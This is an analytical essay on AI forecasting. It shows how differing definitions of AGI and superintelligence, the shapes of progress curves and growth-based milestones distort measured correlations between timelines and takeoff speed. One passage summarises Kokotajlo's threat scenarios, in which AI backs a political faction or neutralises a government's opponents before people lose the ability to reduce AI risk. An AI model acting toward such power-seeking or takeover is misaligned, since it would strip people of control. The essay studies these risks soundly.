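A forecaster who expects AI to reach the reference level in six years and superintelligence in ten would report a timeline of six years and a takeoff of four years if δ were zero. With the same expectations, they would report a timeline of four years and a takeoff of six if they used "AGI" for a milestone they expect two years before the reference level, or a timeline of eight years and a takeoff of two if they used it for one they expect two years after.

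Now suppose that δ is independent of A and D, so that what people mean by AGI has nothing to do with what they expect from AI. The covariance of the reported numbers is

Cov(A′, D′) = Cov(A + δ, D − δ)
= Cov(A, D) − Cov(A, δ) + Cov(δ, D) − Var(δ)
= Cov(A, D) − Var(δ).

The two middle terms are zero because of the independence. Both reported quantities also become more variable:

Var(A′) = Var(A) + Var(δ)
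Var(D′) = Var(D) + Var(δ).

Disagreement about meaning therefore always pushes the covariance down, whatever the true relationship is.

Suppose the true correlation between A and D is +0.5, so that forecasters who expect the reference level sooner also tend to expect a faster takeoff. Let the standard deviation be 3 years for the date and 1.5 years for the duration. The true covariance is then 0.5 × 3 × 1.5 = 2.25. If δ has a standard deviation of 2 years, its variance is 4, and the observed covariance is 2.25 − 4 = −1.75. The variances rise to 9 + 4 = 13 and 2.25 + 4 = 6.25, so the observed correlation is

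−1.75 / (√13 × √6.25) ≈ −0.19.

A moderately strong positive relationship now looks like a weak negative one. The table gives the result for other amounts of disagreement.

| Standard deviation of δ (years) | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.42 |
| 1 | +0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.19 |
| 3 | −0.47 |
| 5 | −0.75 |

The observed correlation is zero when Var(δ) equals the true covariance, which happens here when δ has a standard deviation of 1.5 years. A researcher with this data might report that timelines and takeoff speed are unrelated, even though the forecasters believe the two are substantially linked. If the standard deviation of δ is 2 years, the observed correlation is negative for any true correlation below about 0.89.

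Two years is a plausible figure for a mixed group that includes Agüera y Arcas, Huang and Todd. It would be far too high for the AI Futures Project's forecasters, because they share written definitions. With a figure low enough to fit them, the formula gives almost no distortion.

The effect also depends on how much people disagree about AI itself. If the standard deviations of A and D were 10 and 5 years instead of 3 and 1.5, the same δ would lower the correlation only from +0.50 to +0.38. As forecasts bunch together in the next few years, though, this disagreement shrinks, and differences in meaning affect the correlation more.

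The formula also helps explain Cotra's observation. A forecaster may give an early AGI date because they expect fast progress, use a mild definition, or both, so mild definitions will be overrepresented among the shortest timelines even if nobody picks a definition to suit a forecast. In the example, δ contributes 4 of the 13 units of variance in the reported dates. If a forecaster's AGI date is three years earlier than average, the best linear estimate is that about eleven months of the difference come from a milder definition.

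The analysis so far assumes that all forecasters mean the same thing by superintelligence. This is a generous assumption, because someone who sets a low threshold for AGI may well set a low one for superintelligence too. If each forecaster shifted both milestones by the same number of years, the reported takeoff would equal D again, and the observed correlation in the example would be +0.42, which is weaker than the true correlation but has the same sign.

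Some existing definitions would allow this. AGI Society notes that, within days of the September announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Someone who defined superintelligence by "revolutionary scientific breakthroughs" could argue that AI had reached it within months of meeting Chen and colleagues' standard for AGI. Superintelligence is much further off under the AI Futures Project's stricter definition.

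### Blood pressure and cancer screening

Statisticians call two quantities mathematically coupled when one contains the other or both share a common part. The stroke studies were an example, since recovery contains the early score. Differences in what forecasters mean by AGI resemble the case where the shared part is a measurement error.

Suppose doctors want to know whether a treatment helps people with high blood pressure most, when in fact it does nothing. Two patients both have a usual pressure of 140, but by chance one has a first reading of 150 and the other 130. If both have a second reading of 140, the patient with the higher first reading appears to have improved by 10 points and the other to have got worse by 10, although neither patient's health has changed.

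In 1962, P. D. Oldham discussed this problem of relating change to initial value in an article on repeated measurements of the same people. *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change* states that initial scores and change scores are negatively correlated because they share an error component. The error raises the first reading and lowers the change by the same amount, just as δ makes the AGI date later and the takeoff shorter. In both cases, this lowers the covariance by the variance of the shared component.

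The second reading also has an error, which makes the changes more variable but doesn't affect the covariance. Disagreement over where superintelligence begins has the same effect if it's unrelated to what people mean by AGI.

Lead-time bias, from research on cancer screening, is an even closer match. Suppose a woman has a cancer that will cause symptoms when she is 67 and kill her at 70, whatever her doctors do. If the symptoms lead to the diagnosis, she survives three years after it. If a screening test finds the cancer when she is 63, she survives seven. The test more than doubles her survival time after diagnosis and makes her a five-year survivor, but she still dies at 70. Screening trials therefore usually compare death rates instead of survival times.

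Like the screening test, a less demanding definition of AGI moves the starting point earlier without changing the path, so the measured takeoff is longer. If a forecaster expects a seven-year takeoff instead of a three-year one only because they start counting four years earlier, superintelligence still arrives on the same day, and the longer takeoff is no reason to feel reassured.

Early diagnosis can also save lives, because it gives doctors a chance to treat the disease, so part of the longer survival may be real. Calling a model AGI rarely has consequences of that kind. One exception could have been OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's models once AGI was achieved. Brockman says the term no longer triggers anything in the contract.

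### When the meaning depends on the forecast

A more important difference from blood pressure is that AGI has no true threshold for repeated measurements to approach. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term, told Musser that even the human level is "an arbitrary point". The average of many readings will come close to a patient's usual blood pressure, but Agüera y Arcas would presumably give the same δ each time he was asked what he means by AGI.

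Unlike a random error, a forecaster's meaning of AGI is something we can ask him about. We can also examine why people choose the meanings they do, and some of their reasons involve what they expect to happen next. Todd calls it "rhetorically deflationary" to insist that we already have AGI, because it invites the question of why the world hasn't changed more if AGI is such a big deal. He prefers a stricter meaning partly because AI that can do nearly everything humans can do could also do AI research, and so might set off very rapid progress. Someone who expects little change soon has less reason to reserve the word for something dramatic.

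If so, mild meanings go with long expected takeoffs and δ isn't independent of D. The formula then needs one of the terms that the independence removed:

Cov(A′, D′) = Cov(A, D) + Cov(δ, D) − Var(δ).

If δ and D have a correlation of −0.3 and everything else stays as in the example, the observed correlation falls from −0.19 to −0.26. With +0.3, the observed correlation would be −0.11. I'd guess the negative case is closer to the truth, but nobody seems to have measured the correlation between δ and D.

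Commercial motives may be less of a complication. Siegler thinks Brockman is using "AGI" as a marketing term, and TechSpot suspects that Huang is trying to sell more chips. If they're right, these declarations depend mostly on the companies' commercial interests, so δ could reasonably be treated as approximately independent of the speaker's views about takeoff.

People who use "AGI" to mean superintelligence fit the formula less easily because their δ equals D. Their reported takeoff is zero whether they expect the real one to last six months or twenty years. Including them in a survey adds late AGI dates paired with very short takeoffs, which again lowers the correlation.

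Different definitions explain only part of the pattern, though. Two people who differ only in what they mean by AGI would give the same date for superintelligence, but the groups Cotra describes give different dates. Some people with very short timelines expect AGI to keep economic growth at 2% a year for a while longer, or to add half a percentage point, while others expect something like contact with an advanced alien species within a few years. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that definitions cause some of the disagreement about timelines (survey medians for two definitions of full automation are 69 years apart), but that much of it remains when people share both a definition and the same information. Asking forecasters to date superintelligence as well as AGI would help show whether they disagree about definitions or about what will happen.

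## Milestones on a curve that speeds up or slows down

Suppose two forecasters agree on the trajectory and on how much capability separates AGI from superintelligence, but one of them sets both thresholds higher. If AI starts at 0 on some test and gains 10 points a year, moving the thresholds from 40 and 70 to 50 and 80 delays both dates by a year. The timeline to AGI grows from four years to five, and takeoff still lasts three years.

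Takeoff length stays the same here only because progress has a constant speed. If progress is speeding up, the same 30 points take less time higher on the scale, so the stricter forecaster reports a later AGI and a faster takeoff. If progress is slowing down, those points take more time, so the stricter forecaster reports a later AGI and a slower takeoff. The same kind of disagreement can produce a negative or a positive correlation, depending on the shape of the curve.

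### Progress that speeds up

Suppose the first step in capability takes a year and each later step takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. The time to reach step n is

T(n) = 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ = 5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ).

Four forecasters accept this curve and agree that ASI is three steps beyond AGI. They disagree only about which step to call AGI.

| AGI at step | ASI at step | Timeline (years) | Takeoff duration (years) |
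|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.44 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 8 | 3.36 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 10 | 3.95 | 0.51 |

If A is the timeline and D is the takeoff duration, the formula gives D = 2.44 − 0.488 × A. The correlation is exactly −1, and each extra year of timeline shortens the takeoff by almost six months. If the forecasters had moved only the AGI threshold, each extra year would have shortened it by a full year. Moving both thresholds together weakens the artifact on this curve but doesn't remove it.

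No real process could follow the curve for long, because it fits infinitely many steps into five years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, discusses a similar case called hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. According to the report, friction in finite systems typically slows such growth long before it becomes infinite, bending the curve into an S shape. A pair of milestones could fall on the part of the S where growth speeds up or the part where it slows down.

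### Progress that slows down

In Burtsev's baseline, where AI doesn't help to improve itself, progress slows down the whole way. Capability x grows at a rate of r(1 − x)² per year, so halfway to the limit of 1 it grows at a quarter of its original speed. The time to reach x is

T(x) = x / (r(1 − x)).

Burtsev sets r to 1/24 per year, which puts AGI in 2050, roughly in line with recent expert surveys. The first row of the table uses his thresholds, and the other rows show the effect of changing them.

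| AGI threshold | ASI threshold | Timeline | Takeoff duration | In years, if r = 1/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1/r | 3/r | 24 and 72 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5/r | 2.5/r | 36 and 60 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.67/r | 1.67/r | 16 and 40 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5/r | 7.5/r | 36 and 180 |

Raising only the AGI threshold to 0.6 makes the timeline 12 years longer and the takeoff 12 years shorter. Raising both thresholds by 0.1 lengthens the timeline and the takeoff, because the curve rises so slowly as it nears its limit.

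Changing r also produces a positive correlation, because it scales both numbers together, but this correlation comes from a difference in how AI progresses. Someone who saw only that later AGI dates went with longer takeoffs couldn't tell whether the forecasters disagreed about the pace of research or about how high to set both milestones.

The same rule covers curves of any shape. Raising a threshold by a small amount h delays its date by h/v, where v is the speed of progress when AI crosses it. If both thresholds rise by h, the takeoff duration changes by

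h/v(ASI) − h/v(AGI).

This is negative if AI progresses faster at the ASI threshold than at the AGI threshold, and positive if it progresses more slowly.

Whether a curve counts as speeding up also depends on the scale. In Burtsev's baseline, the ratio x/(1 − x) equals r × t, so it grows at a constant speed. On that scale, AGI is at 1 and ASI is at 4, and a forecaster who raised both by 0.5 would leave the takeoff unchanged. Changing the scale changes what it means to raise two thresholds "by the same amount", but not when AI reaches any particular level.

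The choice of scale also affects real forecasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year. Capability then rises in a straight line if every tenfold increase brings the same gain, but exponentially if capability is proportional to effective compute. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update uses the first kind of scale and puts the leading AI at 161 points, gaining 15 a year. At that pace, raising the AGI and ASI thresholds by 15 points each would delay both dates by a year. But the group expects AI to speed up AI research, so the delay to ASI would probably be smaller than the delay to AGI.

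### What feedback does to the interval

In Burtsev's full model, better AI makes AI research more productive after a half-year delay. The recursive gain sets how strong this feedback is. Burtsev changed only the gain and kept r, the delay and both thresholds fixed.

| Recursive gain | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Takeoff duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| 0.5 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
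| 3 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| 6 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| 15 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The strongest feedback cuts the time to AGI by a factor of about five and the length of takeoff by a factor of 160. Feedback compounds, so its effect is much larger by the time AI reaches the later threshold. Even the weakest feedback shortens takeoff by 19 years, though it brings AGI forward by less than three years.

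Since the thresholds don't move, this coupling is real within the model. Simply changing the pace, r, leaves takeoff three times as long as the timeline, while the strongest feedback makes it a tenth as long. These figures are illustrative, though, and Burtsev says no direct evidence yet determines the gain.

The same model can also produce an earlier AGI with a slower takeoff. Burtsev compares three ways of organising AI research, again with fixed thresholds. Global competition reaches AGI first, after 9.0 years, and takes about 4.4 more to reach ASI. An open ecosystem, in which developers share improvements, takes 9.8 years to reach AGI but only 2.8 more to reach ASI. Closed laboratories are slowest at both stages, taking 10.4 and 6.1 years. Competition mainly adds research effort, which acts like a higher r, whereas sharing strengthens the feedback.

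Even with feedback, progress may not be speeding up when AI reaches the milestones. Burtsev compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how much harder further progress has become, and calls the ratio a reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics. If we ignore the half-year delay, progress speeds up while this number is above 1 and slows down once it falls below 1.

With a gain of 3, it falls below 1 at a capability of about 0.3, well before AGI. Both thresholds are on the slowing part of the curve, so raising both makes takeoff longer, even though feedback has cut takeoff from 72 years to 12. With a gain of 15, AI crosses both thresholds during one burst of progress and is improving faster at the second, so raising both slightly makes takeoff shorter. The same disagreement about definitions would therefore produce a positive correlation in one scenario and a negative one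 in the other.

It may be hard to tell in advance which scenario is closer to reality. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between AI's growing contribution to research and the growing effort that each new advance requires. The outcome depends on the difference between the two growth rates, which they warn is hard to measure in the early phase.

### Thresholds near a ceiling

Some forecasts measure progress by the share of tasks that AI can automate. The simplest curve for a share is the logistic, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% towards 100%. On this curve, the natural logarithm of the odds (the automated share divided by the remaining share) rises at a constant speed.

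If the log-odds rise by 1 a year, AI reaches 90% automation 2.2 years after it reaches 50%, 99% after 4.6 years, and 99.9% after 6.9 years. Each additional nine takes about 2.3 years. If takeoff ends at 99.9%, a forecaster who defines AGI as 90% automation reports a takeoff of 4.7 years, and one who defines it as 99% reports 2.3. The curve never reaches 100%, so a takeoff that must end there, like Davidson's, would never finish.

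AI can keep improving even as the share of tasks it automates flattens. If people do only the tasks that AI can't, they can cover ten times as much work at 90% automation as they could alone, and a hundred times as much at 99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points but multiplies the amount of work they can cover by ten again.

METR's February 2026 model uses a logistic curve for the automation of AI research and development. Thomas Kwa built it in about 15 hours, with eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. He deliberately assumed that AI never automates all of the work, so the forecast needed a milestone below 100%, and he chose 99%. The median simulation reaches that milestone in mid-to-late 2032.

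In the model, the log-odds of automation rise with the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa assumed that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026, and his other inputs imply that the log-odds were then rising by about 0.6 to 1.7 a year. At that pace, setting the milestone at 90% automation instead of 99% would bring its date forward by 1.4 to 3.9 years. The shift in his simulations would differ because automation speeds up software progress and the growth of computing power slows after 2029.

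Kwa also tested how much each parameter affects the date, keeping the 99% mark fixed. Two of them mattered most:

- How quickly further software improvements get harder to find. Even a value near the pessimistic end of his range gives a median of 2034.
- How much more effective compute AI needs to automate further tasks. This pushes the median into 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold increase.

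The division of research between labour and computing power made little difference, because both grow quickly in the model. Moving the milestone from 99% to 90% could therefore matter about as much as the most important parameters.

The AI Futures Project uses a logistic curve for coding, but with a ceiling above 100%. In its August update, the group considers a ceiling of exactly 100% unrealistic because it would mean that humans always remained better at some important coding tasks. With a higher ceiling, the curve passes 100% at a definite date, after which AI can do all the coding. According to METR, the default ceiling is 105%, which Kwa calls "somewhat arbitrary".

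Those five percentage points make a large difference if the log-odds of the underlying curve again rise by 1 a year.

| Share of tasks automated | Years after 50%, ceiling of 100% | Years after 50%, ceiling of 105% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 100% | Never | 3.1 |

With the higher ceiling, the last 1% of tasks takes about ten weeks. Full automation would take 4.6 years with a ceiling of 101% and 2.5 years with a ceiling of 110%. Early data can hardly settle which ceiling is right, because the time to go from 30% to 50% automation differs by only about ten days between ceilings of 100% and 105%.

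The table doesn't give the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In its preferred method, the group fits the curve to how much AI speeds up coding today and how fast that speed-up is growing. If the group changed the ceiling, it would have to adjust other settings to keep the fit, which could offset part of the change in dates. One of those settings controls whether AI masters nearly all coding tasks at once or masters a long tail of difficult ones much later than the rest.

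### Waiting for the weakest ability

The long tail matters most for people who define AGI as AI that can do every task. If AI reaches human level on task i at time Tᵢ, their AGI date is the latest Tᵢ, even if AI reaches human level on every other task years earlier.

Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 used a definition of this kind, asking when machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, pointed out that the first machine to match humans at every mental skill would be much better than humans at many of them. AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* gives the example of arithmetic, where any AI that met the standard would be far beyond human level.

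A hypothetical AI with four abilities illustrates the effect on takeoff. Each ability takes four years to go from human level to far above it, and superintelligence requires all four to be far above human level.

| Ability | Reaches human level (year) | Far above human level (year) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 5 |
| Coding | 2 | 6 |
| Writing | 3 | 7 |
| Memory | 8 | 12 |

If AGI means human level at most abilities, it arrives in year 3 and takeoff lasts nine years. If it means human level at every ability, it arrives in year 8 and takeoff lasts four years. By year 8, three of the four abilities are already superhuman, so only memory still has to become superhuman.

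The strong abilities might also speed up work on the weak one. If superhuman mathematics and coding let researchers finish the work on memory in one year instead of four, superintelligence would arrive in year 9. Takeoff would then last one year under the strict definition and six under the lenient one. The three years saved are a real effect of AI on AI research, but the five-year difference in takeoff length still comes from the choice of definition.

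Memory could realistically be the lagging ability. In *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick described AI as improving rapidly at reading, mathematics and reasoning but hardly at all at memory, which kept it from doing many tasks that people can do. Researchers call such uneven ability "jaggedness".

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.0 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics test but 1.0 below it on a visual reasoning test. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.3 above in mathematics and 0.5 above in visual reasoning. If AGI required only average human ability in these two areas, it would have arrived with Gemini 3 Pro, which was already far above average in mathematics.

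The length of the list matters as well as its contents. Morris and colleagues note that leading theories of cognition have ten to twenty broad categories, while a European classification of work skills has about 14,000 entries. Suppose AI masters the items on either list along the logistic curve whose log-odds rise by 1 a year. The average number of unmastered items falls below one 2.9 years after the halfway point for a list of 20, and 9.5 years after it for a list of 14,000. Using the longer list therefore puts AGI more than six years later, and it shortens takeoff by the same amount if the date of superintelligence stays fixed.

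Leaving out a weak ability has the opposite effect. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) excludes physical abilities such as motor skills, so AGI in this sense can arrive before capable robots do. Genewein and colleagues require only the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, which lets AGI arrive while some abilities still lag. For ASI, they require AI that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Because the first bar is low and the second very high, the takeoff between them is long. They recognise that AI at expert level in all areas would fall between their two milestones, although it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

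They also fix the technology available to the human experts at its 2010 level. Otherwise the threshold would rise as AI gave people better tools. Altman's suggested test for superintelligence has a rising threshold, because it compares AI with a president or chief executive who has AI assistance. As the assistance improves, AI has to do more to pass the test, so superintelligence arrives later and takeoff lasts longer than with a fixed comparison.

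A defender of the every-task standard could reply that only relevant tasks should count. Few people would deny that AGI had arrived just because an AI that can do all of AI research can't judge a wine. This reply works when the missing abilities are trivial, but it doesn't settle cases such as memory, where an AI might do very well at research without the ability but still be unable to replace many workers.

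All of this matters less if AI's weak abilities catch up with its strong ones, because the strict and lenient AGI dates will then move closer together. Toner reports in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that plenty of people she talks to expect this. Morris and colleagues think AI will probably stay uneven, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced AI might learn to remove its own weaknesses. They also expect that very uneven systems could transform society long before AI reaches human level at everything. In the four-ability example, AI is far above human level in mathematics and coding from year 6, two years before takeoff begins under the strict definition.

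## Milestones defined by the speed of change

Most of the milestones discussed so far are levels of ability, which AI can reach quickly or slowly, but others are defined by the speed of change. Someone who defines a milestone as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, and dates it to 2035, is also making a claim about takeoff, because they are predicting that growth will speed up tenfold by then.

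### Tenfold growth

The best-known milestone of this kind is transformative AI, meaning software with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra forecast its arrival in a 2020 report, with a median date of 2050 according to the AI Futures Project. She expressed the impact in terms of economic growth. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold increase. It now grows by 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would have to raise growth to 20–30% a year, enough to double output in under four years.

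Her definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. If businesses are slow to adopt it, AI could count as transformative some time before growth picks up.

To see what such a definition does to a correlation, suppose that the growth rate of world output itself starts growing today, at a constant rate k. After t years it is e^(kt) times its present value, so it has doubled after ln(2)/k years and risen tenfold after ln(10)/k years. If takeoff runs from the first of these points to the second, it lasts

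ln(10)/k − ln(2)/k = ln(5)/k.

With k = 0.5, the tenfold rate arrives after 4.6 years and takeoff lasts 3.2 years. With k = 0.25, it arrives after 9.2 years and takeoff lasts 6.4. Takeoff is about 70% as long as the timeline for any k, so if forecasts differ only in k, the correlation between timeline and takeoff length is exactly +1.

This coupling is real, since k describes how quickly growth accelerates and the thresholds stay fixed. The definition has a separate effect when people disagree about what capable AI will do to the economy. Suppose two economists both expect AI to be able to do all the intellectual work of scientists in four years. One expects growth to accelerate from then on with k = 0.5, and the other expects it to stay at 3% because of regulation and shortages of materials. Both have a timeline of four years if the milestone is defined by capability, but if it is defined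 by growth, the first has a timeline of 8.6 years and the second would say "never". The growth definition makes the second economist sound sceptical about AI progress, even though both expect the same capabilities.

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* names the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable sceptic of the idea that advanced AI will push growth to very high levels, perhaps above 30% in a year.

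Milder disagreement about growth also affects the timeline. In the next table, the date of capable AI does not depend on k, and acceleration starts when capable AI arrives.

| Capable AI arrives (year) | k | Growth rate doubles (year) | Growth rate reaches tenfold (year) | Takeoff duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6.8 | 13.2 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
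| 8 | 0.25 | 10.8 | 17.2 | 6.4 |

Takeoff duration has a correlation of 0 with the arrival of capable AI and about 0.75 with the tenfold date, which marks the end of takeoff. The earlier identity would lead us to expect a high correlation with the end. But duration also correlates with the start of takeoff, at about 0.33, because growth has to accelerate before its rate can double. Dating takeoff from its start therefore doesn't remove the effect if the start is itself defined by a speed.

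### Christiano's doublings

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output rather than AGI or superintelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If a one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling, takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year. At today's rate of about 3%, output takes 23 years to double.

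Christiano expects merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years, and to raise growth to something like 50% before it reaches 100%. He regards output as a good barometer of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. (He also argues that a slower takeoff means faster progress beforehand, which is a claim about the world and not part of the definition.)

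His test can be applied to the first example, in which growth starts accelerating today from 3% a year.

| k | Tenfold growth rate (year) | First four-year doubling ends (year) | First one-year doubling begins (year) | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 12.1 | Slow |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 | Slow |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | Fast |

Takeoff counts as fast when k is above about 0.66, where the growth rate nearly doubles every year. On these curves, that happens only if the tenfold rate is less than three and a half years away. This perfect match between timeline and takeoff speed depends on acceleration starting now. If acceleration started in 20 years with k = 1, takeoff would be just as fast as if it started now with the same k, but the timeline would be long.

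The four-year window creates another link with timelines. Suppose superintelligence doubles world output in the year after it arrives. If it arrives in ten years, takeoff counts as slow as long as growth averages 19% a year over the preceding four years. If it arrives in two years, half of the four-year window has already passed, with growth of about 3% a year. Takeoff would then count as slow only if growth averaged about 37% a year over the next two years.

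Part of this link is real, because a short timeline leaves less time for weaker AI to spread through the economy. But the length of the window is a convention. If the test compared a one-year doubling with a three-month doubling, there would be plenty of time for a slow takeoff even if superintelligence were two years away.

Kokotajlo's estimates show how much the definition can matter. He once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense and about 85% in Christiano's. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires gradual progress, but it also requires people to use the weaker systems on a large scale and regulators to let them.

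*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a related objection. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, it can improve steadily for years without much effect on total output, then dominate the total soon afterwards. Takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's test even though technological progress was gradual.

A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out when this happens, assuming that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1, so the total went from 101 to 200 over those four years, and a little growth in human output completes the four-year doubling. Takeoff is therefore fast rather than slow if AI output grows by more than roughly threefold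 a year.

If AI output grew sixfold a year, for example, it would be only 25 when the one-year doubling began, so total output would have risen by a quarter in the previous four years. AI revenue is currently growing at close to this rate. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used a median estimate of five- to sevenfold annual revenue growth for the leading AI company, though it expected growth to slow. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what AI produces, so its current growth is weak evidence for a fast takeoff.

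The milestone's date depends on both how much AI produces today and how fast its output grows. If AI output triples every year, it takes 4.2 years to go from 1 to 100 and 8.4 years to go from 0.01 to 100. The lower starting point doubles the timeline, but takeoff is equally slow in both cases.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo thinks output is the wrong thing to measure. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI would cause both that loss and faster economic growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and may follow those abilities after different delays. Unless somebody can show that the abilities and delays are similar, there's no reason to expect the two to coincide.

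He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace most workers, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. Designing robots and building factories might take longer than winning a war. Rival superpowers might also keep their best technology off the market, so it never shows up as growth.

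Two of his scenarios separate takeoff speed from growth altogether:

- AI improves gradually, with plenty of warning, but its products take years to spread. By the time they affect the economy, much more powerful AI exists, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. Christiano's test would call this fast.
- A government takes over the country's main computing centres and suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so Christiano's test would call this slow.

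Kokotajlo also notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. A commenter replied that growth had been unusually fast for centuries by then. Britain's population, for instance, grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous 500 years. Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported his argument less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output.

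He would rather define slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning and whether several projects are competing. He accepts that this definition is imprecise. It also makes a correlation with timelines hard to calculate, because someone would first have to quantify those conditions.

The main reply is that people can observe economic effects, whereas a point of no return might pass without anyone noticing. Statistical agencies already publish output figures, and AI Impacts has looked for historical precedents for Christiano's criterion in estimates going back to 10,000 BC. Growth also matters in itself, since a world whose output doubles every year would have very different jobs, incomes and public finances from ours, whoever controlled the AI. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk*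 favours transformative AI as a planning milestone partly because this milestone directs attention to AI's effects on society.

Output figures have their own problems, though, because they depend on a basket of goods. If AI makes half of the basket much cheaper to produce and barely affects the rest, measured output will be almost the same whether the first half becomes ten times cheaper or ten thousand times cheaper. Cotra now prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. In Planned Obsolescence, she calls output a really important yardstick but says it adds complications her argument doesn't need.

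Which measure is better depends on the decision. A finance ministry preparing for mass unemployment needs to know when AI will change the economy. For someone trying to prevent an AI takeover, economic growth may come too late to be a useful measure. In December 2025, Kokotajlo himself gave some weight to an economic measure, calling the date when AI revenue would make up most of the world economy a decent proxy for the arrival of AGI. AI revenue can grow very fast for years before total output does.

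### Speed-ups in coding and research

Milestones for AI research can also include a speed requirement. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts takeoff at the superhuman coder, an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power.

The definition guarantees that coding becomes at least 30 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the real figure would be about 100, because so many copies would be working at once. They forecast that research as a whole would go only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to discuss results and wait for experiments to run.

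Kokotajlo and Lifland based their takeoff forecast on speed-ups like these. For each stage, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then shortened that time to account for how much AI would speed up the work.

| Stage | Time for humans alone, if not zero (median, years) | Speed-up of research at the start | Speed-up at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 | 25 |
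| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 | 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 | 2,000 |

In the median forecast, well over a century of human work takes about one year, although the uncertainty is enormous. If the first milestone had required only human speed, AI would have reached it sooner but given research a smaller boost at that point, and the reported takeoff would have been longer.

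The AI Futures Project has since moved in this direction. Its Automated Coder has a weaker efficiency requirement than the superhuman coder, and its current superhuman AI researcher no longer has to be 30 times as fast or as numerous as human researchers. The group's old and new takeoff forecasts therefore cover slightly different intervals.

The Automated Coder's definition doesn't mention a speed-up, but forecasters can estimate the speed-up that would correspond to it. Kokotajlo's median estimate in August 2026 was a coding uplift of 20, meaning that AI makes coding 20 times as fast. He put the current uplift at 2. In the AI Futures Project's simplest model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially (an uplift of 1 means no help), and Kokotajlo thought it was doubling every five months. For uplift to go from 2 to 20, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about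 21 months.

| Uplift assigned to the Automated Coder | Months until it arrives |
|---|---|
| 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 21 |
| 32 | 25 |

The last row uses the median from the group's full model. Kokotajlo chose a lower number because the full model leaves out the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people.

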